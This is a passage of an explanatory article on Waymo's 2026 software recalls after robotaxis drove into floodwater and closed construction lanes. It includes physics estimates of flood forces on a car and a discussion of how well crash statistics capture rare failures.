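Waymo uses the model to prepare and test its driving software before it is used in such scenes in traffic. The model doesn't control what a car does on the road, so it isn't a safety filter.

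How useful a simulated flood is depends on whether the water acts on the car as real water would. A video model could show a car driving through water that would actually carry it away, much as other video models show a gripper lifting fruit it missed. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Waymo's example flood is a cul-de-sac under stagnant water with furniture floating in it, unlike a flood that can sweep a car off a main road. Waymo didn't report how its driving software handled the scene, and the recall documents don't mention the simulator.

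### What the recall filing supports

The San Antonio car was on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day (FOX Weather, *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*). About two weeks earlier, high water had caught another empty Waymo car in the same city (Government Technology, *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*). The car that was swept away was found in Salado Creek days later (KSAT, *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles*, 2026).

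Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The company described the defect as the possibility that, on faster roads, a car may slow but not stop after detecting a lane that may be impassable. The report's field for the cause is blank.

| Step | What the filing supports | What it leaves open |
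|---|---|---|
| Sense | The sensors picked up the water | Whether they measured its depth or current |
| Estimate | The software recognised that the water might be impassable | How likely it thought this was |
| Predict | Nothing | Whether it predicted that the car could float |
| Judge | The software let the car go on | Why |
| Act | The car slowed | Whether it still had room to stop |

The failure therefore came after detection, but several explanations fit. The software may have estimated that the water was shallow enough to drive through, or it may have had no way to predict what deep water does to a car. It may also have rated stopping as more dangerous than continuing. That would explain why the defect is described only for faster roads, where a stationary car is in more danger, but it is still a guess.

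### Why slowing down wasn't enough

Slowing down is usually a good response to doubt. If braking on a wet road slows a car by 5 m/s every second, the car needs 32 m to stop from 40 mph but only 8 m from 20 mph. The slower car can get closer to the water and see it better before it has to decide whether to stop, though this helps only if it then stops.

Once the car is in deep water, its own speed matters much less than the water's depth and current. Suppose a car weighs 2,000 kg and has a flat, watertight underside of 8 m², 20 cm above the road. Every 10 cm of water above that level displaces 0.8 m³ and takes 800 kg off the tyres. The current also pushes on the submerged part of the car's side, with a force of roughly

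$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho A v^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of water (1,000 kg/m³), $A$ is the submerged area and $v$ is the speed of the current. The table assumes a car 5 m long, a current of 2 m/s from the side and tyres that can resist a sideways force of half the weight on them. It ignores the current's push on the wheels.

| Water depth | Weight left on the tyres | Grip | Push from the current |
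|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 2,000 kg | 9,800 N | 0 N |
| 30 cm | 1,200 kg | 5,900 N | 1,000 N |
| 40 cm | 400 kg | 2,000 N | 2,000 N |
| 45 cm | 0 kg | 0 N | 2,500 N |

In 30 cm of water the car has almost six times the grip it needs, but in 40 cm it is about to slide. If mud on the road reduced the grip at 40 cm from half the car's remaining weight to a fifth, a current of about 1.3 m/s would be enough to move the car. Driving slowly does not change these forces, and it keeps the car in the water longer while the flood may still be rising.

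An error of 10 cm in the estimated depth could therefore lead to the wrong decision, and depth is hard to measure from a car. According to CSBN News (2026), Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told a local news outlet that lidar pulses reflect unpredictably off water, that heavy rain makes it harder to judge depth from camera images, and that radar is no better.

Even a perfect measurement of the water's surface wouldn't give the depth, because muddy water hides the road. A car with a map of road heights could subtract the height of the road from the height of the water, but an error in either would make the depth estimate wrong. The map also couldn't show that the flood had washed away part of the road. The software would have to track ripples or floating debris to measure the current. The filing doesn't mention whether Waymo's cars attempt any of this.

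A car that stopped for every sheet of water would make many false refusals. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin blocked a lane because of water on the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that drivers in the next lane had no trouble getting through (*Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*). That was probably a false refusal, though people misjudge floods too. Later that month, floodwater in Atlanta completely submerged several ordinary cars.

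### Keeping cars away from the water

On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed what the filing calls the approved scope of operation, meaning the conditions in which its cars may drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This first remedy didn't require the software to judge water any better.

This is a sensible response to a situation that the system can't predict reliably, because the depth of the water doesn't matter if no car goes near it. However, the restriction also keeps cars off roads that turn out to be dry, and it only works if a warning arrives before the water. San Antonio had flash flood warnings on 20 April, so they could at least have triggered a weather rule.

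A month later, on 20 May, a sudden downpour in Atlanta trapped an empty Waymo car before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's other triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

Rachael Knudsen, a videographer, had a worse trip that day, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). It took two and a half hours instead of about 20 minutes. Her car first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a Waymo employee had to reverse it out. Like the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian, it had carried out a backup action without detecting that the action was dangerous there. The car then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It later got stuck under a bridge in the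 lane with more water, while cars in the other lane were getting through more easily.

If Knudsen is right about the speed, the second incident differed from the one in San Antonio, where the car had at least slowed. In that case, the software either missed the water or treated it as harmless. The newspaper also asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict, but Waymo did not answer.

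Waymo suspended service in six cities after the May storms, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). NHTSA had already told the company in a letter on 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the filing still lacked a final remedy and that the company must submit an amended report describing one.

Waymo resumed carrying passengers in San Antonio in September. By then it had made its weather alerts react faster and updated its software to detect floodwater and change course more reliably, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Changing course may matter more than detecting the water, because the car in April had detected it. News coverage of the return doesn't identify these updates as the final remedy NHTSA asked for.

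Waymo's cars still had trouble with floods on 18 November, when San Francisco had its wettest 18 November since 1918. At least five got stuck on flooded streets, the mayor said. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026) reports that operators needed half an hour to move one of them remotely out of a flooded junction. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. Stopping is much better than being swept away, but several of these cars blocked traffic in a storm, when emergency crews most need clear streets.

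Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of the next storm. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), the company said that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads". Pausing before the rain starts keeps cars from being stranded or flooded, but it leaves riders without the service.

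### Closed motorway lanes

Roadworks led to a second recall, of 3,871 vehicles, in June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a slip road in April, and on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

This filing explains more than the one on flooding. The software failed to recognise the construction zone (an error in the state estimate), gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (an error of judgement), or both. Waymo's update addressed both errors and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Slowing makes more sense here than in a flood, because a slower car gives workers more time to get out of the way and would hit them less hard.

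By 29 June every affected car had the update, but the problem came back. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California barred Waymo from its motorways in November, after three cars entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo then took its cars off motorways across the country and filed another recall, again without a finished remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

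### Rare failures and a good average

Waymo's crash record is nevertheless much better than that of human drivers, by the company's own figures. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo's cars have 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries, 91% fewer that cause serious injuries, and 92% fewer that involve pedestrians. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* similarly reports, from Waymo's data on 170 million driverless miles, that the cars are 13 times safer than human drivers with respect to crashes with pedestrians.

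The flood recall is consistent with these figures. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious-injury crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars have 9. If a flood then seriously injured one passenger, Waymo's total would rise to 10, which is still 90% fewer than for human drivers. A bad software failure in a rare situation hardly changes an average over all trips. That average is a good guide for somebody choosing how to travel over a whole year, but a poor guide to the risk of taking a robotaxi during a cloudburst.

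Injury figures also leave out failures that hurt nobody only by luck, such as the car in Salado Creek, which caused no injury because it was empty. Waymo pauses its service in storms while many people keep driving, so its record excludes some of the most difficult miles. Unless a comparison with human drivers accounts for the weather, this makes the cars look somewhat safer than they are.

The cars also differ from human drivers in sharing the same software, so one unusual situation can make many of them fail at once. Five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area in May. A fault that is rare per mile can therefore affect a large part of a city's fleet in a single storm. Shared software also lets Waymo restrict every car within hours, as it did on 20 April, which nobody can do with human drivers.
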